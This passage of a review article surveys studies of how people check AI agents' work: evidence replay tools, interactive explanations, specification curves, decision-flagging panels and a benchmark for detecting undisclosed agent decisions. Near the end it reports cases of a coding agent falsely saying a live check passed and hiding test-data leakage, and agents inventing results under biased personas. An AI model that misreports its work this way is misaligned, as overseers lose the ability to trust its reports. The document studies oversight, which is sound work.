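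The two studies are compatible. A clear layout helps reviewers find what they are already looking for more quickly, which would explain why Magentic-UI's users may have found errors faster without finding more of them. Those users often checked the parts with a clear answer, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. For example, a link from the youth price to the aquarium's website saves time for a reviewer who wonders where the price came from, but a reviewer who only redoes the subtraction won't click on it.

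## Whether working with the evidence beats reading about it

Reviewers may miss errors because they only read. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, argue that logs, source links, screenshots and written summaries all turn checking into "a passive reading task". They propose giving reviewers interactive versions of the agent's web pages, which they can click, scroll and search. They compare this with the cognitive forcing used in earlier experiments on AI advice.

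It is hard to test whether working with the evidence helps reviewers more than reading about it, because interactive displays usually change other things as well. For example, a live ticket page lets a family buying aquarium tickets tick the box for residents, but it also saves them from having to find the page. If they then catch an error, it may be because they used the page or only because it was in front of them.

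### Replaying the agent's web pages

After the agent finishes, HANSEL divides the record of the run into pages, each covering consecutive steps at one web address. A language model, GPT-5.4, receives the request, the agent's answer and the record, and picks the pages a reviewer needs to trace how the agent reached its answer. It gives each page a title and copies short passages as evidence, such as a search term, a selected filter or a price. HANSEL then opens the pages in live browser windows, repeats the agent's clicks, typing and scrolling, and marks the passages in red. Reviewers can view the pages side by side or one at a time.

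In one example, a user asked for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit, but the agent searched in Highland Park. It had correctly set the student filter and sorted by price, so a reviewer can change the location on the replayed page and see the right answer. An ordinary link might open the site's default page, where the reviewer would have to set everything again.

To see how well the model chose pages, two researchers labelled 96 runs by hand. On average, the agents took 12 steps and visited 5 pages, but only about 3 steps and 2 pages were relevant to tracing the answer. The model found 86 percent of the relevant pages, and 80 percent of the pages it picked were relevant. The researchers judged 84 percent of the marked passages valid. Some of the rest were reasoning that did not appear on the web page.

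The definition of relevance matters more than these rates. The researchers' labels and the model's instructions both exclude failed attempts and abandoned plans, which keeps the display short. HANSEL would therefore probably omit the unsuccessful search for a youth price in the aquarium task, although the reviewer could still find it in the full record. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted traces to summarise such failed attempts because they show what the agent did not find.

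### Faster checks, but not clearly more errors caught

Zhang and colleagues tested HANSEL with 14 people from a university, eight of whom did not use agents. Each person checked eight answers, four of them wrong, alternating between HANSEL and a chat display that showed the agent's answer and links to the pages it had visited. Both displays also offered the full step-by-step record. Participants had five minutes per task, could search the web and had to submit the answer they believed was correct. The counts in the table are calculated from the paper's percentages.

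| | Answer and links | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct submissions when the agent was wrong | 17 of 28 (60.7%) | 19 of 28 (67.9%) |
| Correct submissions when the agent was right | 25 of 28 (89.3%) | 27 of 28 (96.4%) |
| All correct submissions | 42 of 56 (75.0%) | 46 of 56 (82.1%) |
| Average time for a correct submission | 168 s | 130 s |
| Perceived effort, from 1 to 7 | 4.39 | 2.89 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.82 | 6.05 |

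People who reached the right answer did so faster and with less effort when they used HANSEL, and both differences were statistically significant. After adjustment for differences between tasks, they were about 43 seconds faster with HANSEL. The difference in accuracy was not significant (p = .29). When the agent was wrong, HANSEL's advantage was only two answers, and a rough 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in accuracy is −18 to 32 percentage points. The study is therefore good evidence that HANSEL speeds up correct checking, but weak evidence that it helps people catch more errors.

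Correct submission, like recovery in Cohen and colleagues' experiments, is a stricter measure than error detection. Someone who noticed the wrong city but then chose the wrong apartment would count as a failure. HANSEL makes answers easier to repair, so it could increase correct submissions without helping anyone notice more errors.

The time saving could still matter in everyday use. According to the cost-benefit account of overreliance, people check more often when checking takes less effort. This study couldn't test that because the researchers asked participants for correct answers and watched them work.

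Screen recordings of the correct reviews suggest how reviewers spent their time. With the chat display, people often rebuilt the agent's search in their own browser, and one repeated each of its sorting and filtering steps. With HANSEL, they nearly always started from the selected pages, and in half of the correct reviews they never left the tool. They opened the full record only 5 times in 46 correct reviews, compared with 33 times in 42 with the chat display. Reviewers may therefore be unlikely to look for an important page that the model leaves out.

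The rise in confidence is harder to interpret because the averages cover all tasks. They do not show whether people became more confident when they were wrong, as Magentic-UI's users did with the linked trace. In interviews, some participants described the pages as a starting point for their own checks. Others mainly looked at whether the agent had taken the expected actions and accepted the answer without examining whether those actions were right, so people can evidently be as passive with a live page as with a log.

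### When there is no page to show

Zhang and colleagues also describe a run in which the agent had to find the nearest wheelchair-accessible bar to the Mummers Museum in Philadelphia. Its reasoning included the phrase "Answering using domain knowledge", and it did not base its answer on any page it had visited. The answer could have been right, but a reviewer had nothing to check it against. HANSEL would show no evidence pages for such a run. Zhang and colleagues expect the missing evidence to alert the reviewer, but their user study did not test this because it did not include the task.

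The prediction is reasonable when the whole answer lacks a source. An empty display is much more likely when the agent has not looked anything up, so it gives the reviewer evidence that a fluent summary would not. Partial gaps are harder to see. If the aquarium agent guessed only the youth price, HANSEL could still show real pages with the adult price and the cost of the passes. The reviewer would have to notice that one of the numbers in the calculation had no red mark on any page.

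### Stepping through a solution

A larger experiment tested interactive displays of mathematical reasoning. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 125 students who checked solutions to school word problems. One problem asked for the area in square feet of a bathroom with 10 six-inch tiles along its width and 20 along its length. The correct solution converts the sides to 5 and 10 feet and multiplies them to get 50.

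Each student saw ten solutions in one of four formats:

- ordinary text, with the steps written out in full
- interactive text, which revealed one step at a time
- an interactive program, with each step as a line of simple code and a panel that tracked the variables
- an interactive graph, with quantities in boxes and lines for the operations that connect them

In the three interactive formats, students could move backwards and forwards through the solution with playback buttons. These formats also placed the problem beside the solution, summarised its key numbers and gave each quantity its own colour.

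Nine of the ten solutions contained an error, each of a different type, such as a wrong unit conversion or a missing step. Students said whether each solution was correct and, if not, where it went wrong.

| | Correct verdicts | Faulty step identified | Average time | Possible error detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s | 71–82% |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s | 78–90% |
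| Interactive program | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s | 81–92% |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s | 84–95% |

The paper's abstract calls the first column an error detection rate, but the figures include the one correct solution. A student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90 percent, better than any of the groups. Writing D for the error detection rate and F for the false rejection rate, as before, gives

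Accuracy = (9D + 1 − F) / 10

The ranges in the last column of the table come from letting F take any value from 0 to 1. The ranges for ordinary text and the graph do not overlap, so the students with the graph must have caught more errors, however they judged the correct solution.

Students given the new formats may also have been more suspicious, and each student saw only one correct solution, which is too few to rule this out. But suspicion alone would not help much in finding the faulty step in a solution of four to seven steps. The large difference in finding that step suggests that the new formats made errors easier to recognise.

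Zhou and colleagues report exactly the same overall test result for correct verdicts, locating errors and time, which is probably a copying error, so their pairwise comparisons are more informative. All three interactive formats beat ordinary text on correct verdicts and locating errors, but none was significantly faster. The three formats did not differ significantly from one another in correct verdicts.

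These results are the best evidence in this group that a display can help people catch more errors, but interaction may not be the reason. Students could step through a solution but could not change a number or ask a question. The summary, colours and layout may explain most of the improvement. One sign of this is that students did about as well with the program format, which showed the whole solution at once, as with the text that appeared step by step.

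Reviewing an agent is also harder because the reviewer may need information that the explanation doesn't contain. The students had all the information they needed on the screen and could do the arithmetic themselves. A graph of the aquarium calculation would show that the youth price feeds into the total, but a reviewer would still need the website to check the price.

### Understanding the reasoning without judging it better

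*ReTrace* distinguishes more clearly between understanding and error detection. Its diagrams divide a model's reasoning into phases, such as defining the problem, finding a first solution and checking it. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, groups and summarises the text, and users can expand each block down to the original wording. One layout shows the phases as blocks filling the screen, and the other places them on a timeline.

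Eighteen people each examined three pieces of reasoning, one as raw text and one in each of two diagram layouts. They summarised the model's strategy better with the diagrams, scoring a median of 1.5 out of 2 compared with 1 for raw text. They also found the diagrams easier to use, and 17 of the 18 preferred one of them to the raw text. With the diagrams, their estimates of how much of the reasoning was spent on checking were typically off by 0.3 percentage points, compared with 14.6 for raw text. This improvement is unsurprising, since the diagrams displayed the proportions directly.

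Participants did not judge the answers more accurately with the diagrams, though the questions were so easy that there was almost no room for improvement. Seventeen people judged the answer correctly with raw text, 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline. Even on harder questions, a reviewer who knew that a model spent most of its reasoning on checking would not know whether the checks were any good. The diagrams didn't save significant time either, perhaps because people had to explore and click through them.

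### Letting another model point to the error

A display can also show reviewers where to look. *XAgen* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for people who build and correct workflows in which several agents pass work to one another. The tool turns the log into a flowchart, lets users comment on each output and uses another language model to assess whether each task succeeded. The model outputs yes, no or unsure, with a reason. The tool scores these verdicts as 1, 0 and 0.5 respectively and shows their average over past runs as a ring around a box in the flowchart.

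Eight people from the researchers' organisation tried to improve two workflows that had deliberately been set up badly. One produced a webpage without proper styling, and the other wrote a literature review with a table that listed little more than authors, years and links. Participants rated XAgen above a combination of raw logs and AgentOps, a commercial monitoring tool, and liked its flowchart best. Three said XAgen's judge helped them identify the responsible agent or quickly pointed them to likely problems, and one called its feedback "sometimes even more thorough than my own." Some copied the judge's reasons into their new instructions for the agents.

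These are ratings and interview comments. Wang and colleagues did not measure how often the flags were right, how quickly people found errors or whether their corrections worked, but plan to in later work. Participants also knew from the start that something needed fixing, whereas a reviewer with a finished answer does not.

A more basic limit is that the judge's instructions include the task description, the expected output, earlier human feedback and the agent's answer, but not the web pages or other evidence behind the answer. It can detect a missing column in a table, but it could not tell a guessed youth price from a real one. The rings could also mislead a hurried reviewer. An agent that succeeded nine times and failed the tenth would still average about 90 percent, and the reviewer would have to open the details to find the failure.

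### A procedure for questioning an agent

Before language-model agents became common, researchers had studied how to make reviewers question an agent. The US Army developed the After-Action Review, a guided discussion of what happened in an exercise and why. In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) tested a version for reviewing AI agents. A facilitator first explains the setting and the agent's objective. For each decision, the facilitator goes over what was supposed to happen, then the reviewer describes what did happen and why, and records what they learned. At the end, the reviewer draws lessons from all the decisions.

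The agent in the experiment played a custom version of the strategy game StarCraft II. In each of up to 40 rounds, it decided how to spend its resources on troops or future income. Participants who knew this kind of game could watch a replay and read an explanation of the agent's reasoning, which showed the moves it had considered. They had to find faults in the agent's reasoning, not just bad moves, and identify the part of the explanation that revealed each fault.

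People who followed the procedure found more of the faults, and a larger share of what they reported was correct, which is a better result than they would have had by merely becoming more suspicious and reporting more of everything. They did better on every fault and were, on average, almost six times as likely to find a given one. That ratio alone does not show how many faults they still missed, since it could mean finding 60 percent instead of 10, or 12 percent instead of 2.

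Both groups had the same game and the full explanation, so the procedure made the difference. The experiment does not show which part of the procedure helped. Reviewers may have benefited from comparing each decision with what they expected, explaining it in their own words, or taking the decisions one by one. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues suspect that asking people to label faults also helped them see patterns beyond single cases.

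In the aquarium task, a reviewer following this procedure would state that the agent was supposed to find the youth price on the website, then look at what it found. The reviewer would have a good chance of noticing the guess. But the method needs a facilitator and a lot of patience, so while it may be justified for a military exercise or a new aircraft, it is too much work for planning a family's day out.

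### What produced the gains

The evidence is strongest for structure, because the game study changed the procedure but kept the explanation the same. Structure, in the form of a clearer layout, also seems to explain at least part of the gains with the mathematical displays, since students saw the same reasoning in every format.

Better access to evidence probably explains most of the time HANSEL saved. People with the chat display spent much of their time finding the relevant pages and setting the filters again, which HANSEL's users did not have to do. Ten of the 14 participants also said the red marks directed their attention to the right places, and a static screenshot could include the same marks.

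None of these experiments isolates the effect of interaction. Zhang and colleagues could do so by giving one group live pages and another group screenshots of the same pages with the same marks. Zhou and colleagues could compare their coloured graph with and without the playback buttons. Without such comparisons, the claim that reviewers do better because they stop reading passively is plausible but unproven.

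The clear advantage of a live page over a screenshot is that a reviewer can try alternatives. Changing Highland Park to Detroit brings up different apartments, and ticking the aquarium's box for residents could bring up different prices. But the reviewer must still think to try them. HANSEL's study included a similar question about a children's museum in Seattle, but the request stated that the family lived in Washington State, so participants had no assumption about residency to discover.

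## Whether showing assumptions and alternatives changes reviewers' judgement

An agent could tell the reviewer about the residents' box, but how much this helps depends on the message. A family from Seattle could read the assumption "Used standard admission prices" without learning that residents pay less. If the message were "assumed you live outside Washington State", the family would know the assumption was false but not whether it mattered. For that, they need to know that residents have their own prices and that, in the invented example used earlier, the passes would then lose them $20 instead of saving $100. With a list of the agent's assumptions, such as the one in the Specification design, the reviewer still has to work out what else the agent could have chosen and how the result would differ.

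### Several sound answers to one question

Multiverse analysis is a statistical method for displaying such differences. Researchers list the defensible choices at each stage of a study, such as which data to exclude and which other factors to control for, then run many combinations and look at the whole spread of results. In 2013, Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken described these branching possibilities as a "garden of forking paths". When 29 research teams used the same data to investigate whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with dark skin, 20 found significant evidence of bias and 9 did not.

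Agents disagree in the same way. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had agents built on four language models carry out almost 5,000 analyses of three datasets. One task was to estimate from American election surveys whether people who watch more television news hold policy views closer to their stated ideology. All the agents estimated the same quantity from the same data, but their estimates ranged from negative to positive. They had made different choices, such as how many other variables to include and whether to combine survey years. A reviewer with only one of these reports could check every line of code, find nothing wrong and still not know that another sound analysis had found the opposite.

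A specification curve shows all the results in one figure, ordered from lowest to highest along the top. Below them is a grid with a column for each analysis and a row for each available choice. A mark means that the analysis in that column used that choice.

The table below does this for the aquarium passes, using the earlier invented prices with the correct youth price of $20 and a hypothetical extra $5 per ticket at weekends.

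| Saving from the passes | −$20 | $40 | $100 | $160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident prices | ■ | ■ | | |
| Non-resident prices | | | ■ | ■ |
| Weekday visits | ■ | | ■ | |
| Weekend visits | | ■ | | ■ |

Residency changes the saving by $120, and the day of the visit changes it by $60. A family from Seattle can ignore the two columns on the right, and if they only go on weekends, they will save $40.

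### One extreme analysis or several

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a specification curve in *Agentic Path Maps* with 48 novice analysts, recruited mainly through a university. The participants knew some statistics but not enough to build a multiverse analysis themselves. Each worked on two questions during a one-hour video call: whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs, and whether size affects the chance of winning fights between capuchin monkeys.

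For each question, the researchers had an agent called DataVoyager carry out nine analyses that experts had designed for BLADE, a benchmark for data-analysis agents. They chose questions for which the results ranged from negative to positive.

Participants first recorded their existing beliefs by moving a line to the relationship they thought most likely, then widening or narrowing a fan of 100 grey lines to show what else seemed plausible. For one question, they then saw a single one of the agent's analyses, always the one with the highest or lowest result, along with its choices, the reasons for them and the code. For the other, they saw a specification curve with either all nine of the agent's analyses or three of them (the lowest, the median and the highest). The researchers then hid the results, asked participants for their beliefs again and had them rate the effort involved.

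The main measure was Weight of Advice, which is how far people moved from their first belief towards the agent's result. The researchers also measured three types of cognitive load on scales from 1 to 9. Intrinsic load comes from the task's complexity, extraneous load comes from how the material is presented, and germane load is the productive effort that goes into learning.

| Several analyses compared with one | Standardised effect (interval) | Difference |
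|---|---|---|
| Weight of Advice on an extreme result | −0.63 (−0.99 to −0.24) | −0.28 |
| Distance of final belief from the median result | −0.38 (−0.76 to 0.00) | −0.95 standard units |
| Width of the plausible range | 0.09 (−0.23 to 0.39) | 2% of the slider |
| Reviewing time | 0.96 (0.68 to 1.25) | 138 seconds |
| Intrinsic load | 0.40 (0.10 to 0.70) | 0.67 points |
| Extraneous load | 0.31 (−0.06 to 0.67) | 0.41 points |
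| Germane load | 0.17 (−0.17 to 0.50) | 0.18 points |

People who saw several analyses gave much less weight to extreme results. If a family guessed it would save $80 and the agent reported $140, a reduction of 0.28 in Weight of Advice would mean the family moved its estimate about $17 less towards the agent's figure.

The paper calls the first effect very large and the second large, using a scale on which 0.4 counts as very large. That scale was designed for correlations, which can't exceed 1, but the interval for reviewing time goes up to 1.25. On the scale used for the Magentic-UI checklist, where 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, the effect on Weight of Advice would be medium and the effect on distance from the median small to medium.

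### Less anchoring, but hardly more doubt

The range of values participants considered plausible barely widened after they saw results that pointed in opposite directions, although such results should have made them less certain. Seven participants said they dealt with the disagreement by widening their uncertainty, five by settling on the median analysis and four by looking for the one correct analysis. One of those four also described choosing the analysis closest to what they already believed. Showing alternatives can therefore give people a new number to anchor on, or let them pick the answer they wanted.

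The median is not necessarily the truth. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues say that a multiverse has no single correct conclusion, and they treat a swing towards an extreme as misleading. That is reasonable, but it means the study tests anchoring. None of the nine analyses was an error that participants could have caught, so the results don't measure error detection rates.

The choice of baseline also favoured the specification curve. People who saw one analysis couldn't have known it was the most extreme of nine, so it wasn't careless of them to move their views towards its result. An agent picking one of the nine at random would get the highest or lowest only two times in nine. Its result would usually be nearer the median and would mislead people less.

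The researchers also departed from their preregistered plan by removing Weight of Advice values below −0.5 or above 1.5. They had a good reason: the formula can produce extreme values when someone's first belief is close to the agent's result. A person who guesses $139, sees $140 and settles on $130 gets a weight of −9. But they made this decision after seeing the data, and keeping those values would have been another possible analysis. The result for movement towards the median doesn't depend on this formula and is in the same direction, although its interval reaches zero.

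Showing nine analyses instead of three seemed to add little. Weight of Advice fell by a further 0.08, and germane load was slightly lower with nine. But only 24 people saw each version, and the interval for that change in Weight of Advice runs from −0.25 to 0.10, so the extra six analyses could have helped almost as much as moving from one analysis to several. Three may be enough for a reader, but an agent must run all the analyses to find the lowest, median and highest results.

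The study more clearly supports the idea that people need to see alternatives. When asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 participants named a specific variable or statistical model that the analysis could have used instead. Ten more wanted to change the variables or models but didn't say how. One of these ten said they were too "rusty" to think of suitable methods. The question did not directly ask for alternatives, so some participants may have had ideas they did not mention.

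The experiment did not test the situation that motivated it, in which readers know which alternative applies to them. A family knows where it lives and can pick the right column, but novices who saw nine analyses of monkey fights had no such knowledge and could learn only that the answer changed with the analysis. Alternatives may well help the family more, since it can act on them.

### When agents write the alternatives

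Experts built the alternatives in this study, but a product would have to rely on agents to build them. In the experiment by Bertran and colleagues, an AI auditor passed 3,303 of 4,946 runs, or 67 percent. The rest had faults such as invented results or an estimate of the wrong quantity. Many of the failures came from agents told to look for support for the hypothesis. With neutral instructions, 23 percent of runs failed, from 5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 29 percent for two other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also the auditor, so it may have been lenient with its own work.

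A faulty analysis could easily end up at one end of a specification curve, where readers are most likely to notice it. Showing it would then make the result look less certain than it is. A designer could screen the alternatives first, but that means trusting another model's judgement.

Instructions can also shift the whole set of results that reviewers see. Bertran and colleagues gave agents personas ranging from sceptical of the hypothesis to openly determined to confirm it. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the two extremes, depending on the dataset, and auditing did not remove the effect. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports that personas with different beliefs were enough to produce opposing conclusions from the same data in politics, public health, psychology and biology.

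That paper proposes reducing the spread to one number, the m-value, which is the probability that another path through the analysis would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. The researchers estimate it by having agents try many plausible paths and record the results. If the four columns in the aquarium table were equally likely, a reported saving of $160 would have an m-value of 1/4. An m-value takes seconds to read, but the family couldn't learn from it that the answer depends on where they live.

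### Seeing an alternative or having to imagine it

Showing people an AI's second answer doesn't necessarily help them notice when its first is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. Showing people its top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right. When it was wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant (p = .213). The second answer may often have been wrong too. A short list of answers works better when it covers every possibility, such as "resident" and "non-resident".

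*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) found evidence that seems to favour assumptions over alternatives. The 214 participants did writing tasks with an AI that produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's implicit assumptions, another considered how the outcome would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase cognitive load. Participants nevertheless considered the "what if" questions more helpful, so ratings were again a poor guide to performance.

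People in the "what if" group had to imagine the other outcome, whereas the specification curve would have shown it to them. Someone reviewing a plan to compare ticket prices can ask what would happen if the agent used different prices without knowing that the saving would become a loss. The two experiments are therefore compatible. Asking people to look for assumptions seems to make them more careful, while displaying the other results gives them information they couldn't easily produce themselves. But the tasks and measures were too different to tell which helps more.

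### Pointing out choices while the agent works

Producing results from alternative paths takes a lot of resources, so some designers show only the agent's choices and let the user ask about the rest. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who used agents daily. Ten often watched their agents for mistakes, and one had stopped a run after seeing the agent look in the wrong folder. But most found the traces illegible, and watching felt like wasted time.

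The researchers then built Sidecar, a panel that sits beside the agent's chat in the browser. A second language model reads the user's prompt, the agent's reasoning and its code or images as they arrive. It looks for choices the agent made that the prompt left open, such as a layout, a formula or one reading of an ambiguous instruction. Once it has enough evidence, it lists them under "Decisions worth reviewing". Clicking a line opens a card with the passage that revealed the choice. In the paper's example, a user asks for a tool for organising potluck dinners, and a card flags the formula the agent wrote to calculate how many dishes a given number of guests needs.

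Other cards describe additions the user might want, such as tracking allergies. The user can discuss any card in the panel without changing the agent's work.

Sixteen employees of a large technology company tried Sidecar. Half made short videos and half built small web tools, and each person did one task with Sidecar and one without. The instructions were deliberately vague, so the agents had many choices to make. Sidecar showed 54 decisions and 58 suggestions, and participants opened 40 percent of them. The table gives median ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

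| Statement or measure | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understood what the AI was doing | 4.5 | 5.0 | .268 |
| Noticed choices the AI made unasked | 5.0 | 6.0 | .242 |
| Considered alternatives they would not have thought of | 4.0 | 6.0 | .021 |
| Felt involved in what the AI was doing | 3.5 | 5.0 | .005 |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5.0 | .003 |

The statement about noticing choices the agent made unasked is closest to the purpose of decision cards, but its rating did not rise significantly. With 16 people, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement. The interviews are more encouraging, as six participants said they had discovered unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. One saw what kind of game the agent was building and stepped in. Without Sidecar, the same person did not understand the agent's work until they saw the finished screen. Another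 participant said the cards revealed "places where I had to make decisions that I didn't think about."

These are people's own accounts, and Pu and colleagues tested the cards and the chat together, so the chat may have produced some of the benefit. They also had no complete list of the agents' choices to check the cards against, so the share of those choices that the cards disclosed is unknown. Many participants paid more attention to Sidecar than to the code in the main chat, so they may have become less likely to notice anything the second model left out.

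Mental demand doubled with Sidecar, partly because participants did more work. They spent 13 percent of the waiting time on other browser tabs, compared with 35 percent without Sidecar, when some shopped or read email. Participants welcomed the extra thinking about the task itself, but were less happy about having to interpret suggestions and relate them to what the agent was doing, especially when the suggestions concerned work several steps ahead. One participant described how following up one idea kept bringing up another.

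Which of an agent's decisions are worth disclosing also depends on the reviewer. A designer with no programming background received cards about the algorithm in her web tool, some of which described real gaps. She had deliberately left such matters to the agent and would rather have known why it had picked a particular font or spacing.

### Approving a spreadsheet step by step

Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, object to agents that write formulas and restructure data while the user is away. By the time the user returns, later steps depend on those changes, and the cells show values but not the reasoning behind them. After trying an early version with eight people, the researchers built Pista, an agent for Microsoft Excel that stops whenever it changes data or makes a decision that affects later steps.

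Before the run, Pista lists decisions the user may want to make, such as how to handle missing values. At each stop, it shows the formula, the cells involved and an explanation. The user can ask questions or correct that step. If later steps depend on the correction, Pista redoes them in a new branch and keeps the old one, so the user can switch between them to compare results. People in the early trial had hesitated to make changes because they couldn't predict the effect on later steps.

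In the main study, 16 people with Excel experience completed one task with Pista and one with a version that made all its changes at once and then summarised them. Each task had five requirements, such as calculating prices from another sheet or removing duplicate entries.

| | All at once | Pista |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requirements met | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Issues detected per session | 1.75 | 2.12 |
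| Points covered when explaining the agent's work | 2.94 | 4.38 |

Participants understood the agent's work better with Pista. Their explanations covered more of its steps, mechanisms and formulas, a statistically significant difference (p = .015). Fifteen of the 16 used the branches, which suggests people will explore alternatives when it is easy and reversible. Participants' corrections in Pista were less than half as long as their prompts to the other version.

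But the spreadsheets were hardly any better. The paper does not report a significant difference in either requirements met or issues detected, and participants left nearly half the requirements unmet with both versions. The issue count includes issues the tool found as well as those people noticed, so it doesn't measure human error detection. It also isn't adjusted for how many issues there were to find in each session.

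Sabouri and colleagues conclude that people need to take part in decisions as they happen and that better review afterwards is not enough. Several participants described catching problems they would otherwise have missed, but the comparison group received only a finished sheet and a summary. To test the conclusion, the researchers would need a group that saw the same formulas, explanations and branches after the run ended.

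Participants also trusted Pista more. One said that because of this, they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". This is concerning because the results improved so little. Approving each step may make people feel they have checked the work even when they have missed its errors.

### Whether the effort defeats the purpose

People delegate work to save effort, so asking them to study a grid of alternatives or approve a series of steps seems counterproductive. Sabouri and colleagues acknowledge this problem and warn against making participation so demanding that it defeats the purpose of having an agent.

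Under the formula used earlier, a check is worthwhile if p × q × L exceeds the effort it takes. For the residency assumption, q, the chance that a check reveals the mistake, was close to zero. It rises to nearly 1 once the family members see the resident and non-resident results side by side, because they know where they live.

If reading the alternatives takes them the same extra 138 seconds as in the data-analysis study, that time costs them $1.15 at the earlier rate of $10 for 20 minutes. If they live in Washington State and visit on weekdays, buying the passes by mistake would cost them $20. The display is then worth reading if the chance of this mistake is above about 6 percent. It probably wouldn't be worth reading for a pizza order.

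The novice analysts also received several analyses that they could not have produced themselves. Two more minutes of reading is a large increase over glancing at a single result, but it is little time compared with designing those analyses. Some of the effort may be avoidable. Participants in the data-analysis study wanted to filter the paths, start with a simpler overview and see which path the agent recommended. Marking a recommended path might save time, but it could also restore the anchoring that the alternatives were meant to reduce.

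The objection is much stronger when an agent makes many choices. Ten choices with two options each give 1,024 combinations, and nobody would read a curve with that many columns. An agent could vary one choice at a time and show only those that substantially change the result, but it would then miss choices that matter only in combination. Running the alternatives also takes money and computing time, neither of which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues measured. Some actions also can't be repeated to compare results. For example, an agent can look up the prices of both sets of tickets, but it shouldn't buy both.

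They recommend showing alternatives when the stakes are high, the task involves many criteria and the right answer depends on the user's circumstances. Users may not need alternatives if they are willing to answer a question before the run, and don't need them if the task has only one valid answer. For the aquarium passes, one sentence would be enough: "If you live in Washington State and visit on weekdays, the passes cost $20 more than daily tickets."

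## Whether agents report their own assumptions and uncertainty accurately

In the user studies, people wrote the Magentic-UI checklist and designed the alternative analyses. In a product, the agent or another model monitoring it would have to do this, and it could report something that did not happen, omit a choice that mattered, or state the wrong degree of confidence.

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of inaccurate or incomplete reports by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In one task, Codex was asked to speed up a program and check that it could still reach a live online service. It reported that the check had passed, but the program had only reused a stored response. In another, it recommended a classifier that scored 75 percent instead of 71.7 percent, without mentioning that some of the extra training examples came from the data used to score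 it. These were single runs of tasks built to reproduce known problems, so they don't show how often Codex makes such reports.

### Learning from users' complaints

To measure omissions, researchers need to know which choices mattered. Sun and colleagues used users' complaints to identify these choices for their test, FeedbackTrace, which contains 100 sessions from a collection of real conversations between programmers and coding agents. In each session, the user corrected the agent, rejected its approach, reported a failure or revised a requirement because of what it had done. The researchers traced the complaint back to the decision that prompted it and cut off the record just before the user complained. A model then reads the record and names the decision that the user most needs to confirm. In one session, the agent's clean-up risked deleting data that the user wanted to keep.

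The reference answer for each session states the agent's decision, its effect and what the user should confirm. It cites one or two pieces of evidence, each either a paragraph the agent wrote or a tool call with its result. The evidence is sufficient if it directly supports every factual claim in the answer, and minimal if removing any piece would leave a claim unsupported. A command without a successful result proves only that the agent tried. The complaint does not count as evidence.

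Each decision also has a criticality label. An agent must disclose a decision that breaks an explicit instruction, changes the meaning of the task, risks substantial rework or would probably change the user's choice. Less risky decisions that are easier to reverse are "worth disclosing" if they affect something like cost or quality. Two reviewers agreed on 93 of the 100 sessions. But human reviewers had changed a quarter of the criticality labels that a language model had drafted, so the boundary between labels is not obvious.

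### How many decisions the models found

Sun and colleagues gave eight models the record in two forms, as raw history in chronological order and as an Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph (EBG). The graph groups each request with the actions and replies that followed, and sorts the groups by task. An ordinary program builds it without a language model and keeps the original text.

Two other language models scored each answer 1 for a full match with the reference decision, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for a miss. The table gives the average score and the number of sessions in which the model cited at least one piece of the reference evidence.

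| Model | Score, raw history | Score, EBG | Evidence found, raw history | Evidence found, EBG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.480 | 0.493 | 55 | 61 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.513 | 0.508 | 54 | 58 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.460 | 0.485 | 53 | 57 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.378 | 0.480 | 48 | 60 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.420 | 0.505 | 55 | 61 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.443 | 0.518 | 51 | 57 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.415 | 0.480 | 54 | 60 |
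| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.258 | 0.280 | 34 | 37 |

Partial matches count toward the score, so a model can score 0.5 without fully identifying half the decisions. The paper's failure counts make it possible to separate full matches from partial ones for Luna, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. With EBG, these models fully identified 34 to 45 of the 100 decisions, depending on the model and the judge. They partly identified another 21 to 25 and missed the rest.

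EBG raised the score for seven of the eight models. Most of the gains are small for a test with 100 sessions, although their consistency is encouraging. Better access to the record would probably not fix the remaining failures, because the model already had the reference evidence in every failure that Sun and colleagues examined. The models ran with extended reasoning turned off or set low, so these results may understate what they can do.

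In another respect the test was too easy, because the instructions told the models that every record contained a decision worth disclosing. Sun and colleagues therefore ran a second test on three models, using 50 records with such a decision and 50 without one. With EBG, Luna flagged 94 percent of the first group but also 84 percent of the second, while GLM-5.3 flagged 54 and 16 percent. The models could barely tell the two groups apart with the raw history, where the d′ values calculated from these rates are between 0.1 and 0.3, compared with 0.6 to 1.1 for EBG. Each value has a standard error of about 0.3.

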